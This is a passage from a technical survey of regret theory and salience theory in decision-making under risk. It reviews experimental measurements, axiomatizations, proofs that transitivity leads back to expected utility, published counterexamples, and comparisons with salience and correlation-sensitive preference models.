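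Later measurements cast doubt on whether regret aversion is common. Somasundaram and Diecidue again found that it predominated, in *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (2018), although participants' risk attitudes did not match the theory's predictions. But Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng could not confirm that regret aversion predominates in a much larger online sample, in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain* (2023). They used the trade-off method with 986 people, who chose between health outcomes, hypothetical sums of money or sums that some of them might receive. After excluding people who misunderstood the task or gave implausible answers, they could classify the regret functions of 312.

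The result depended on the measure of curvature. Q was convex for 181 people and concave for 131 when judged by the area under the curve. It was convex for 51, concave for 84 and unclear for 177 when judged by changes in its slope. Exponents fitted to the average data did not differ significantly from 1 in any of the three groups, though those fitted to the medians were between 1.26 and 1.55. Overstatement did not explain the results, because people who could win money did not report higher amounts than those making hypothetical choices.

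Andersson and colleagues also included a choice for which regret theory allows only one answer, and 66 of the 312 people answered differently. Expected utility requires the same answer, as does prospect theory if w(1/2) is at most one half, so these people may have made mistakes. That possibility weakens the result as evidence against regret theory.

The rest of their data may also be noisy. More than half of the original sample failed the initial checks. For the median person, x₃ and x₄ were only $2.50 apart, and the procedure located each amount only to within a dollar. If random error makes Q look less convex, as it did in the simulation by Baillon and colleagues, a noisier sample will seem less regret averse even if its preferences are the same. Andersson and colleagues answer that their conclusions held under stricter exclusions, and that the online subjects took about as long as the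 students in a pilot. They also mention later findings that the trade-off method can bias estimates of utility, though nobody had yet established how this affects Q. Experimenters can avoid chained measurements, and the errors that build up over three choices, by testing for correlation sensitivity in a single choice.

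## The axioms of regret theory and what adding transitivity does to them, 1993 to 2024

The experiments that measured regret assumed that people follow the regret rule and then estimated each person's c and Q. Axioms instead are conditions on preferences alone. If a person meets all of them, functions exist with which the rule represents her choices. An experimenter can test each condition separately, and a theorist can work out what follows from adding transitivity.

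### Savage's axioms without transitivity

Sugden based his 1993 axioms for choice between two options on Savage's. He dropped transitivity, strengthened some of the other axioms and redefined "is as probable as". He made the other changes because Savage's theory also relies on transitivity in places where this is easy to miss.

One of these is reasoning by cases. Suppose f is at least as good as g if an event A occurs, and also if it does not. In symbols, fAh ≽ gAh and hAf ≽ hAg for every h. In Savage's theory f ≽ g follows in two steps:

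f = fAf ≽ gAf ≽ gAg = g.

Joining the two steps requires transitivity. The regret rule satisfies the principle even without transitivity, because a regret value is the sum of a part from A and a part from the other states. But a theorist who gives up transitivity has to assume the principle separately, as Fishburn did in *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty*, which Sugden extended.

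Probability causes a similar difficulty. For Savage, two events are equally probable if a person is indifferent between winning a prize on one and winning it on the other. If her preferences are transitive, swapping the two events' payoffs within any option then makes it no better or worse for her. In regret theory such a swap can matter, because it changes the joint distribution of the two options' payoffs. But if heads and tails are equally probable, the preference between two options stays the same when the heads and tails payoffs are swapped in both. Indifference between two simple bets guarantees this only if preferences are transitive, so regret theory has to include it in the axioms or in the definition of equal probability.

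### Diecidue and Somasundaram's axioms

Diecidue and Somasundaram (2017), in *Regret theory*, chose axioms that match the trade-off method, so that an experimenter can check them for one person at a time. Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, restates them for a finite list of states. Let αᵢf be the option f with its payoff in state i replaced by α, and say that f dominates g if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some state that the person does not ignore. The axioms are:

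- Completeness, as in expected utility theory.
- Strong monotonicity: if f dominates g, then f ≻ g.
- Continuity: a strict preference survives any small enough change in the payoffs.
- d-transitivity: if f dominates g and g ≽ h, then f ≻ h. Likewise, if f ≽ g and g dominates h, then f ≻ h.
- Trade-off consistency: if αᵢf ~ βᵢg, γᵢf ~ δᵢg and αⱼx ~ βⱼy, then γⱼx ~ δⱼy, for any states i and j that the person does not ignore.

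Replacing d-transitivity with full transitivity gives axioms for expected utility. Diecidue and Somasundaram therefore describe regret theory as a minimal departure from it.

d-transitivity permits the cycle among D, P and S, because none of the three dominates another. It does rule out some odd behaviour. Someone who prefers S to P must also prefer S to any version of P with a fee deducted. The regret rule satisfies the axiom because ψ rises with the payoff received. If f dominates g, then ψ(fᵢ, hᵢ) is at least ψ(gᵢ, hᵢ) in every state and greater in some, so f has a higher regret value against h than g has. Liu's proof relies instead on Q being convex, which is unnecessary. It also uses the inequality Q(a + b) ≥ Q(a) + Q(b) where a and b can have opposite signs, and there it can fail. With Q(d) = d + d² for positive d, Q(3 − 1) is 6 but Q(3) + Q(−1) is 10.

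Trade-off consistency means that the advantage of one payoff over another has the same size wherever it occurs. The other payoffs of f and g are the same in both of the first two indifferences, so the advantage of α over β must offset exactly the same difference as the advantage of γ over δ. The two advantages should then be interchangeable in any other choice.

People who weight payoffs by rank, as in the 1992 version of prospect theory, violate this. Suppose someone values money linearly and gives the better of two equally likely payoffs a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6:

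| First option | Second option | Values to her |
|---|---|---|
| 26 on heads, 50 on tails | 20 on heads, 59 on tails | 35.6 and 35.6 |
| 83.50 on heads, 50 on tails | 70 on heads, 59 on tails | 63.4 and 63.4 |
| 26 on heads, 10 on tails | 20 on heads, 14 on tails | 16.4 and 16.4 |
| 83.50 on heads, 10 on tails | 70 on heads, 14 on tails | 39.4 and 36.4 |

The first two rows imply that 26 against 20 is worth as much to her as 83.50 against 70. Since she is indifferent in the third row, she should also be indifferent in the fourth, but she prefers the first option there. The weight of the 26 and the 20 changed because they were the worse payoffs in the first row and the better ones in the third. Four choices like these could show whether a convex Q comes from regret or from probability weighting, which the measurements in Barcelona and Rotterdam did not settle.

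Diecidue and Somasundaram also report that their axioms separate utility from regret, which means that ψ(x, y) takes the 1982 form Q(c(x) − c(y)). Trade-off consistency, as Liu words it, is too weak to imply this form, because every ψ of the general 1987 form satisfies it. The first two indifferences imply that ψ(α, β) = ψ(γ, δ), and the last step requires only this equality. The 1982 form also requires equal advantages to add up to equal advantages: if ψ(a, b) = ψ(a′, b′) and ψ(b, c) = ψ(b′, c′), then ψ(a, c) = ψ(a′, c′).

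### Why transitivity leads back to expected utility

The axioms suggest that adding transitivity to regret theory gives expected utility. For the linear rule, which averages ψ over the states, a direct proof takes only a few lines. Take the rotated options again, where X pays h, m, l in three equally likely states, Y pays l, h, m and Z pays m, l, h. X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X all have the regret value

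K = ⅓[ψ(h, l) − ψ(h, m) − ψ(m, l)].

If K were positive, the person's preferences would form a cycle, and if it were negative, she would cycle the other way. Transitivity therefore requires K to be zero, so that

ψ(h, l) = ψ(h, m) + ψ(m, l)

for every three payoffs. Now fix any payoff r and define u(x) = ψ(x, r). By the equation and skew-symmetry, ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for all x and y. The regret value of A against B becomes

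p₁[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + … + pₙ[u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)] = EU(A) − EU(B),

and the person maximises expected utility.

Tversky's 1969 theorem assumed that people compare payoffs through differences in subjective value. The result here derives those differences, but its proof needs an event that divides into three equally likely parts.

### Other ways of evaluating regret

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) proved in *Transitive regret* that changing how regret is averaged across states does not allow transitive choices that depart from expected utility. This holds even if a person gives the state she would regret most more weight than its probability.

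They define a regret lottery Ψ(X, Y), which lists the values ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ) with the probabilities of their states. A preference is regret based if there is a continuous function V such that

X ≽ Y if and only if V(Ψ(X, Y)) ≥ 0.

In the linear rule, V is the average, but V can be any continuous evaluation. ψ must be zero when the two payoffs are equal, rise with the payoff received and fall with the payoff forgone. It need not be skew-symmetric, so regret and rejoicing can differ in strength. They prove that a complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic preference is regret based if and only if it is an expected utility preference. Giacomo Lanzani later obtained a parallel result for correlation-sensitive preferences.

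Rotation is again the key. X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X produce the same regret lottery, so V gives the same verdict on all three, whatever V is. The same is true of any rearrangement π of payoffs among equally likely states. Call the common regret lottery R. Applying π again and again eventually brings back X, and there are two cases:

1. If V(R) ≥ 0, then X ≽ πX ≽ π²X ≽ … ≽ X. By transitivity, all these options are equally good.
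2. If V(R) < 0, none of those preferences holds. By completeness, the opposite strict preferences all hold, and they form a cycle, which transitivity forbids.

Only the first case can occur, so the person is indifferent between X and πX. Proposition 1 of the 2011 paper extends this to any two options with the same lottery. A transitive person who follows regret theory therefore cannot be correlation-sensitive.

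The last step uses the sure-thing principle, which holds because changing a payoff that two options share does not change the regret lottery. Since preferences now depend only on lotteries, whether a person prefers ½L + ½N to ½M + ½N cannot depend on N. Suppose that L ≽ M but ½M + ½N ≻ ½L + ½N for some N. The second preference must then hold for every N. Setting N equal to M gives M ≻ ½L + ½M, and setting it equal to L gives ½L + ½M ≻ L. By transitivity M ≻ L, which contradicts L ≽ M. Replacing smaller shares one at a time proves the same result for other fractions, and continuity extends it to the remaining weights. This result is the independence axiom, so a utility function exists by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

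The theorem makes the scarcity of cycles in experiments a bigger problem for regret theory. A person who compares options state by state and violates expected utility must have cyclic preferences among some options, however she evaluates her regrets. Defenders of the theory therefore cannot explain the scarcity by giving up only the averaging. They can still argue that experimenters tested the wrong options, since the theorem guarantees a cycle only among some options and does not establish how strong the preferences in it are.

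### The counterexamples of 2024

Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, pointed out that Proposition 1 was false as printed. It assumed that preferences were transitive, continuous and regret based, but left out completeness and monotonicity, which the main theorem included.

In one of their counterexamples, ψ(x, y) = x − y and V is minus the average absolute difference:

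V(Ψ(X, Y)) = −(p₁|x₁ − y₁| + … + pₙ|xₙ − yₙ|).

V is never positive, and it is zero only when X and Y pay the same in every state. So X ≽ Y holds only when the two options are identical. The coin-toss options B and B* have the same lottery, with the payoffs of 8 and 2 swapped between heads and tails, but V is −6 in both directions. The person finds neither at least as good as the other, so she is not indifferent between them. But her preferences are transitive, because X ≽ Y ≽ Z can hold only if all three are the same option. They are also continuous, because the set of options at least as good as X contains only X and is therefore closed.

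In the other counterexample, V is always −1. No option is then at least as good as any option, including itself, so transitivity holds vacuously.

In both counterexamples, as in the second case of the proof above, V(R) is negative. Without completeness, the opposite preference does not follow, so no cycle arises. The counterexamples refute the proposition as printed but not the theorem, because a person who cannot compare B with B* does not meet the theorem's conditions. She does not even prefer a sure 9 to a sure 8. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal conceded that the proposition fails without completeness and restated it with all the theorem's assumptions, which they said had been implicit.

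The correction exposed a less obvious weakness in the 2011 paper's continuity assumption. The paper had not defined continuity, but the intended version was continuity with respect to convergence in distribution. Under this condition, if every option in a sequence is at least as good as Y, and their lotteries approach the lottery of X, then X is at least as good as Y. In the constant sequence B, B, B and so on, every lottery already equals that of B*, and every member is at least as good as B, so B* must be too. Exchanging B and B* gives the reverse, so the person is indifferent between them. This form of continuity therefore assumes Proposition 1 outright and rules out correlation sensitivity even without transitivity.

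Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, repaired this by assuming only continuity with respect to convergence in probability. A sequence of options now approaches X only if, for any given amount, the probability that their payoffs differ from those of X by more than that amount shrinks to zero. B, B, B does not approach B* in this sense, because their payoffs always differ by 6. The proof begins with rearrangements of equally likely states, as above. If the relevant probabilities are fractions, dividing the states finely enough makes them equally likely. If some are irrational, the proof replaces both options with approximations on a fine grid of states and gives them a common payoff in the small part left over. The approximations have the same lottery and so are equally good, and by continuity the original options are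 equally good too.

The stronger form of continuity then follows from the weaker one, as does first-order stochastic dominance. If one lottery dominates another, their payoffs can be arranged so that the better one pays at least as much in every state, and by Proposition 1 the rearrangement makes no difference to someone with transitive preferences. The main theorem still holds under a weaker assumption than originally intended.

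### Independent lotteries

All these proofs rearrange payoffs among shared states. This doesn't work if a separate draw decides each option's payoff, because X, Y and Z become three copies of one lottery. The SSB formula then gives each a regret value of zero against the others, for every ψ. In this setting, transitive preferences need not follow expected utility.

What it leaves room for is weighted utility, which the economist Soo Hong Chew introduced in 1983. Each payoff has a value v(x) and a positive weight a(x), and the utility of a lottery is the weighted average

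U(L) = [p₁a(x₁)v(x₁) + … + pₙa(xₙ)v(xₙ)] / [p₁a(x₁) + … + pₙa(xₙ)].

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. The corresponding regret function is

ψ(x, y) = a(x)a(y)[v(x) − v(y)].

Putting it into the SSB formula and writing A(L) for the denominator of U(L) gives

ψ(L, M) = A(L)A(M)[U(L) − U(M)].

Since A(L) and A(M) are positive, L ≻ M exactly when U(L) > U(M), so preferences are transitive. Fishburn proved the converse in 1983, that a transitive SSB preference must be a weighted utility preference.

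How much this demands depends on the number of payoffs. With three, suitable weights exist for every increasing ψ, so a cycle among independent lotteries requires at least four different payoffs. With four payoffs x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₄, transitivity requires

ψ(x₁, x₃)ψ(x₂, x₄) = ψ(x₁, x₂)ψ(x₃, x₄) + ψ(x₁, x₄)ψ(x₂, x₃).

The function Q(d) = d + d² fails this test. If the four choiceless utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the left side is 36 and the right side is 28. The function therefore allows a cycle even among independent options. For example, the first option could be a 26 percent chance of 3 units of utility, the second a sure 1 unit, and the third a 49 percent chance of 2 units, with 0 otherwise. The first beats the second by 0.08, the second beats the third by 0.04, and the third beats the first by 0.33.

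Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan found a regret function that avoids such cycles and keeps the 1982 form. It is

Q(d) = sinh(d/β) = ½[exp(d/β) − exp(−d/β)],

where a smaller β means a stronger departure from expected utility. L is then at least as good as M if the expected value of exp(c/β) divided by the expected value of exp(−c/β) is at least as high for L as for M. This is weighted utility with weights exp(−c(x)/β), so the worst payoffs weigh most. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan state that preferences are transitive only with this form, but they overlook the straight line, which it approaches as β grows. A sine curve also works if the utilities span a short enough range. It is concave, however, so a regret-averse person whose preferences over independent lotteries are transitive must have the sinh form.

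The same person can still cycle when the options share their states. Take D, P and S with the earlier utilities and β = 1:

| Comparison | Regret value, one state table | Regret value, separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| P against D | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| S against P | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D against S | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With the state table she prefers P to D, S to P and D to S. With separate draws she ranks D first, S second and P last, with ratios of 9.4, 7.4 and 7.2. Only the comparison between P and D changes, because S always pays 4. A regret theorist can therefore use weighted utility to get both transitive preferences and the Allais choices, but only for someone who never has to choose between options that depend on the same events.

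Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, doubt that people compare independent lotteries payoff by payoff. A gambler who loses at roulette is more likely to regret missing a craps game as a whole than to think about each possible roll in a game he did not watch. Bikhchandani and Segal therefore replace ψ(x, y) with ψ(x, Y), the regret or rejoicing from receiving x after turning down the whole lottery Y, and call the result distribution regret.

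Transitivity simplifies this model. Let c_Y be the sure amount that is exactly as good as Y. A transitive person prefers X to Y whenever she prefers X to c_Y, so the single number c_Y can replace the whole forgone lottery. If V is an average, transitive preferences satisfy distribution regret exactly when they satisfy betweenness. This condition, weaker than independence, requires a mixture of two lotteries to be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Weighted utility satisfies it, with ψ(x, c_Y) = a(x)[v(x) − v(c_Y)]. Bikhchandani and Segal's formula for this case omits the factor a(x), and without that factor it would reduce to expected utility.

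If V need not be an average, distribution regret also covers rank-dependent theories and others in which one indifference curve determines all the rest. Bikhchandani and Segal construct a transitive preference that the model does not cover. But it includes so many theories unrelated to regret that transitive choices between independent lotteries are weak evidence about whether regret influenced them.

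### Cycles near every option and far from it

Bikhchandani and Segal use the rotated payoffs to show that, for options that share their states, one cycle under the linear rule implies other cycles, both close to every option and among distant options. They measure the distance between two options by the square root of the average squared difference between their payoffs.

*Regret in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2018) gives the full construction for nearby options. Each option beats the next by qK, where q is the total probability of the three rotated states and K is the surplus from the rotation proof. The preferences weaken as q shrinks, but they always form a cycle.

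A cycle among distant options can be constructed with a coin and a die. If the coin lands heads, the options pay the rotated h, m and l. If it lands tails, the die picks one of the six ways of distributing three enormous prizes among the three options. Any two options then receive each pair of prizes equally often in either order, so the regret values from tails cancel and the cycle from heads remains. The prizes can be chosen to put the options as far apart as one wishes.

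This means that cycles cannot be confined to small stakes in the natural way, by letting regret aversion fade as payoffs grow. Even if ψ(8000, 0) exactly equalled ψ(8000, 4000) + ψ(4000, 0), the cycle over 8, 4 and 0 would still exist, and the enormous prizes would extend it to choices with very high stakes.

A rule that does not simply average can keep the two apart. Bikhchandani and Segal provide examples in both directions, and a simple rule shows how they are possible. Let g(d) be 0 for differences up to 4, rise steadily to ½ at a difference of 8 and stay there, with g(−d) = −g(d). Let s be the average absolute difference between the two options' payoffs. The person prefers X to Y if

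(average difference) + t(s) × (average of g)

is positive. First let t(s) be 1 − s when s is below 1, and 0 otherwise. When two options differ by at least 1 on average, she simply compares their expected payoffs, so she never cycles among options that are all this far apart. But if the rotated payoffs 8, 4 and 0 have a total probability of 0.03, and the options otherwise pay the same, then s is 0.16, the average of g is 0.005 and each option beats the next by 0.0042. She cycles among nearby options and among no distant ones.

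The opposite pattern occurs if t(s) is 0 up to s = 1 and rises to 1 at s = 2. She then follows expected payoffs among nearby options, but her preferences cycle over 8, 4 and 0 when the three states are equally likely.

Bikhchandani and Segal use this separation to question what experiments on cycles can show. They argue that an Allais experiment with small prizes is good evidence about large ones, because the fear of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure fortune should grow with the fortune. But if cycles come from a lack of thought, even a reliable cycle in choices over a few pounds would not show that people have cyclic preferences about insurance or investments.

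Even if regret theory holds only for options that are close together, the rules for different options are still connected. Suppose each option W has its own regret function ψ and its own V, which apply only in its neighbourhood. The rules must agree where neighbourhoods overlap. A chain of overlapping neighbourhoods links any two options, so all the regret functions can be taken to be the same, and any two versions of V must agree on the sign of every regret lottery they share. As a result, either every neighbourhood contains cycles or none does.

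This gives a testable prediction. Suppose two options differ only in what they pay on two unlikely, equally probable events. If a person is indifferent between the options when they pay nothing otherwise, she must remain indifferent when they pay a large salary otherwise, as long as the events are improbable enough. Someone whose choices between such bets changed with the salary would violate even this local version of regret theory.

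## Salience and correlation-sensitive preference, 2012 to 2025

People who compare options state by state may be attending to the states in which the payoffs differ most, rather than anticipating regret. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012) builds a theory on this idea. One version of it has the same choice rule as regret theory, which led theorists to ask how far the two overlap and which axiom of expected utility the theories drop.

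### Salience theory

The salience of a state in which the two options pay x and y is a number σ(x, y). Bordalo and colleagues' main example is

σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is positive. Two properties of σ do most of the work:

- Ordering: a state becomes more salient when the gap between its payoffs widens at either end. For example, 8 against 0 is more salient than 8 against 4.
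- Diminishing sensitivity: a state becomes less salient when both payoffs are positive and rise by the same amount. With θ = 0.1, σ(4, 0) is 0.98 but σ(8, 4) is only 0.33.

A third property, reflection, says that turning gains into losses does not change which of two states is more salient.

The person ranks the states from most to least salient and multiplies the probability of the state ranked k by δᵏ, where δ lies between 0 and 1. If v is her value function, she prefers the first option when

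p₁δᵏ¹[v(x₁) − v(y₁)] + … + pₙδᵏⁿ[v(xₙ) − v(yₙ)] > 0,

where k₁ to kₙ are the ranks. If δ is 1, this is expected utility. A smaller δ means that she neglects the less salient states more.

Bordalo and colleagues apply the rule to Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem. The riskier option pays 2,500 with probability 0.33, nothing with probability 0.01 and z with probability 0.66. The safer option pays 2,400 with probability 0.34 and z with probability 0.66. Most people choose the safer option when z is 2,400, which makes its payoff certain, and the riskier one when z is zero.

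Let v(x) = x. When z is 2,400, the most salient state is the one in which the riskier option pays nothing, followed by the one in which it pays 2,500. Leaving out a factor of δ that all terms share, the value of the riskier option against the safer one is

−0.01 × 2,400 + δ × 0.33 × 100,

which is negative if δ is below about 0.73. When z is zero, Bordalo and colleagues assume that people treat the options as separate draws unless told otherwise. The most salient state is now 2,500 against nothing, and the value is

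0.33 × 0.66 × 2,500 − δ × 0.67 × 0.34 × 2,400 + δ² × 0.33 × 0.34 × 100.

This is positive for every δ, so anyone with δ below 0.73 makes the usual choices.

If a single draw decides both options, they pay z in the same state. That state has no effect on the choice because the payoffs are equal, so the Allais pattern should disappear. Regret theory makes the same prediction for the same reason. When Bordalo and colleagues tested this, 80 percent of people chose the same way for both values of z.

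The theory also explains some attitudes to risk without a curved value function. Suppose someone can exchange a sure 8 for an even chance of 12 or 4. The loss is more salient than the gain (0.33 against 0.20), so she refuses. If the bet instead offers a 1 percent chance of 404 and otherwise 4, which is also fair, the gain is more salient and she accepts. Regret theory also predicts the refusal of the first bet if choiceless utility, c, is concave. Bordalo and colleagues argue that regret theory has difficulty with this refusal, but that is true only if c is linear, which makes a regret-averse person indifferent to a fair even bet.

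### Why smooth salience weights fit the regret rule

Bordalo and colleagues mention a smooth version of the theory, in which a state's weight depends directly on its salience and not on its rank. The person multiplies each probability by δ to the power −σ(x, y). She then rescales the weights, but since σ(x, y) = σ(y, x), the rescaling is the same for both options and does not affect her choice. This gives the regret rule with

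ψ(x, y) = f(σ(x, y)) × (v(x) − v(y)),

where f is an increasing function, in this case f(σ) = δ^(−σ). Swapping x and y reverses the sign, as it should.

Regret aversion, meaning that ψ(h, l) > ψ(h, m) + ψ(m, l) for payoffs h > m > l, follows from ordering. The difference v(h) − v(l) is the sum of v(h) − v(m) and v(m) − v(l). A state that pairs h with l is more salient than one that pairs h with m or m with l, so the whole difference gets a larger weight than either of its parts.

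Smooth salience theory therefore predicts preference cycles. With δ = 0.7, θ = 0.1 and v(x) = x, ψ(8, 0) = 11.38, ψ(8, 4) = 4.50 and ψ(4, 0) = 5.66. If three options pay 8, 4 and 0 in rotated order, each beats the next by a third of 11.38 − 4.50 − 5.66, or about 0.40. Bordalo and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which one die roll determines the payoffs of two options. Across the six faces, one option pays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other pays 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1. They assume that people notice that such options are rearrangements of each other and discard all but one. This removes the cycle among exact rearrangements, but after small changes to the payoffs, the options are no longer rearrangements and still form a cycle.

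Weights based on rank do not fit the regret rule, because a state's rank depends on the other states in the table. Suppose δ is 0.75 and z is 2,400 in the Allais problem above. The riskier option's value is then −24 + 0.75 × 33 = 0.75, so the person chooses it. Now take a probability of 0.001 from the states in which both options pay 2,400, and let the riskier option pay 2,500 there and the safer one 2,000. The change helps the riskier option and hurts the safer one. But the new state is more salient than 2,500 against 2,400, which drops to third place. The value becomes

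−24 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.75² × 33 ≈ −5.1,

and she switches to the safer option. No function ψ can produce this switch, since the new state would add a positive term and leave the others unchanged. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in payoffs can have large effects under the ranking, and say they use it because it is easy to work with. Their main results also hold with smooth weights.

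### Which theory contains which

Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, compare smooth salience theory with both forms of regret theory. Their first theorem, the argument from ordering above, is that any preference that fits salience theory with ordering also fits the general regret theory of 1987, with regret aversion.

Their second theorem starts from the 1982 form, ψ(x, y) = Q(c(x) − c(y)). Let v be c, measured from c(0), let the salience of a state be the distance d between the two choiceless utilities, and let f(d) = Q(d)/d. Multiplying f(d) by the difference in utilities gives back Q. The salience function has more of the properties that Bordalo and colleagues want as the conditions become stricter:

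| Conditions on Q and c | Properties of the salience function |
|---|---|
| Q is increasing, and strictly convex for positive differences | Ordering |
| In addition, c is strictly concave for gains and strictly convex for losses | Ordering and diminishing sensitivity |
| In addition, c(0) = 0 and c(x) = −λc(−x) for losses, with λ positive | Ordering, diminishing sensitivity and reflection |

The regret-averse person in the earlier examples, with Q(d) = d + d², therefore makes the same choice from every pair of options as a person who feels no regret but gives more weight to states in which the options' utilities differ more. If the utilities differ by d, this second person gives the state a weight of 1 + d, so a difference of 2 units gets a weight of 3 and a difference of 1 gets a weight of 2.

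The 1982 theory is thus a special case of salience theory with ordering, which is a special case of the 1987 theory. Not every salience model with ordering fits the 1982 theory, however. With v(x) = x and the salience function above, ψ(4, 0) is greater than ψ(8, 4), so c would have to be concave for gains. But when one payoff is a gain and the other a loss, salience depends only on the difference between them, so ψ(5, −5) equals ψ(6, −4). Comparisons of this kind would require c to be a straight line, so no c can satisfy both conditions.

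An earlier version of Herweg and Müller's paper, *Regret Theory and Salience Theory* (2019), reached a different conclusion. It treated salience theory as a special case of the 1982 theory, without regret aversion, because salience theory satisfies Diecidue and Somasundaram's axioms. The argument fails because those axioms do not guarantee the 1982 form.

In *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty*, the economist Songyu He (2024) showed that the 1982 form of regret theory is equivalent to "swapping independence" together with some basic conditions. Swapping independence requires that, if two states are equally likely, swapping one option's payoffs between them does not change which option is preferred. If it also held for three equally likely states, it would imply expected utility.

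Salience theory can violate the two-state condition. In the coin table at the start, A pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, B pays 8 and 2, and B* pays 2 and 8. If A's payoff on heads is raised to 10.80, then for someone with smooth salience weights, δ = 0.7, θ = 0.1 and v(x) = x, the value of A is about 0.07 against B and −0.08 against B*. She chooses A over B but B* over A, which is impossible with the 1982 form of regret.

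For payoffs of zero or more, Songyu He also determined where the two theories overlap. Apart from expected utility, a preference fits both exactly when it has the 1982 form and

- c is concave,
- Q(d)/d rises with d for positive d, and
- Q(d)/d stays above some positive number as d approaches zero.

The second condition is weaker than convexity. The third excludes the power function Q(d) = dʳ with r above 1, which Herweg and Müller include and which Bleichrodt and colleagues used to measure regret. Herweg and Müller match it to a salience function of k·ln(d) and δ = e^((1−r)/k). But as d approaches zero, Q(d)/d also approaches zero, so f must be zero for states in which the options pay the same. They overlook this case in their proof of the second theorem because they treat the slope of Q at zero as always positive. Those states do not affect choice, so a zero weight there is harmless, but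 He's definition of salience theory requires every weight to be positive.

The stricter definition affects predicted behaviour. Suppose one option is 10 units of utility worse in one state but better in several equally likely states, by smaller amounts that add up to 10. If Q(d) = d², the loss counts for 100, ten gains of 1 count for 10, and a thousand gains of 0.01 count for only 0.1, so an advantage divided into small enough pieces counts for almost nothing. If Q(d) = d + d², the small gains always count for at least 10 in total. Salience theory as He defines it allows attention to magnify a difference, but requires the difference to also have value apart from that attention.

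### Caring about regret and overlooking states

Despite this overlap, the two theories explain choices differently. A regret-averse person knows the probabilities and cares about what she misses. In salience theory, the person cares only about what she receives, but gives too much weight to some states and too little to others.

This matters when someone wants to help her. Suppose she pays more than the fair price for insurance. If she wants to avoid regret, part of the price buys something she values, and talking her out of the purchase could make her worse off. If her attention is distorted, she may be paying more than the insurance is worth by her own value function, and pointing out how rarely the loss happens could help her. Lanzani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory*, concludes that choices alone can hardly distinguish the theories and that evidence from the brain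 is essential.

Some choices can still help distinguish regret from salience. Hiding the forgone payoff after the choice can remove regret, as Battigalli and colleagues' model shows, but it should not affect salience, because the person sees all the payoffs when she chooses.

Prices are another source of evidence. Regret theory explains preference reversals by a cycle, but Tversky and colleagues traced most of them to overpricing of the $-bet. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that a person who prices a bet on its own compares it with having nothing, which makes winning the salient state. A bet that pays x with probability p is then worth

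x × p / [p + (1 − p)δ].

Someone with δ = 0.65 prices the $-bet ($16 with probability 0.31) at $6.54, well above its expected value of $4.96. She prices the P-bet ($4 with probability 0.97) at $3.92, close to its expected value of $3.88. When she chooses between the two, their payoffs determine which states are salient, and the ranking rule favours the P-bet. This result is sensitive to δ, and at 0.7 she would narrowly choose the $-bet. But on this account the reversal comes from overpricing the $-bet, as Tversky and colleagues found, and does not require cyclical preferences.

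### Preferences over joint distributions

Theories of both kinds give a verdict on every joint distribution. In *Correlation Made Simple* (2023), Lanzani made this the starting point. He represents a person's preferences by the set of joint distributions for which she finds the first option at least as good as the second. The reverse of a joint distribution swaps the two options, so that every pair (x, y) becomes (y, x). Three axioms do the main work:

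- Completeness: for every joint distribution, either it or its reverse is in the set.
- Strong independence: if two joint distributions are in the set, so is any mixture of them. If one of the preferences is strict, so is the preference in any mixture that includes it.
- Continuity: if she strictly prefers the first option under p but not even weakly under q, a mixture with enough p gives a strict preference for the first option, and a mixture with enough q does not.

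A person satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a skew-symmetric function ψ such that she finds the first option at least as good exactly when

the sum over all pairs of p(x, y)ψ(x, y) ≥ 0.

The reason is geometric, at least for finitely many payoffs. Strong independence means that the set contains every mixture of its members. By completeness, a joint distribution lies outside the set only if its reverse is strictly in it, so any mixture of joint distributions outside the set is also outside it. A flat boundary must therefore separate the two groups, and it lies where a weighted sum equals zero. Continuity ensures that the sum also classifies joint distributions on the boundary correctly. Reversing a joint distribution reverses the preference, so the weights can be chosen to satisfy ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x).

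The theorem covers both the 1987 regret theory and smooth salience theory. It also shows that the ordering property of salience theory conflicts with expected utility, because it implies regret aversion. Lanzani points out that diminishing sensitivity is compatible with expected utility, where it amounts to risk aversion over gains.

Strong independence is weaker than ordinary independence, as the Allais choices with 2,500 and 2,400 illustrate. The joint distribution r gives (2,500, 2,400) with probability 33/34 and (0, 2,400) with probability 1/34, where the riskier option's payoff comes first. The choice with z = 2,400 is a mixture of r, with weight 0.34, and (2,400, 2,400), with weight 0.66. If one draw decides both options, the choice with z = 0 mixes r and (0, 0) with the same weights. Strong independence then requires the same preference in both choices, because a state in which the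 options pay the same amount cannot favour either.

With separate draws, the choice with z = 0 includes the pair (2,500, 0), with probability 0.33 × 0.66 ≈ 0.22. This pair appears neither in r nor in (0, 0), so the joint distribution is no longer a mixture of the two, and strong independence does not link the choices. Ordinary independence still does, because it applies to the two lotteries separately, and each is still a mixture with the same 0.66 chance of nothing. Smooth salience weights with δ = 0.7, θ = 0.1 and v(x) = x give these values for the riskier option:

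| Choice | Value of the riskier option against the safer one |
|---|---|
| z = 2,400 | −1.0 |
| z = 0, one draw | −1.0 |
| z = 0, separate draws | 8.1 |

The last row violates ordinary independence. All three rows satisfy strong independence.

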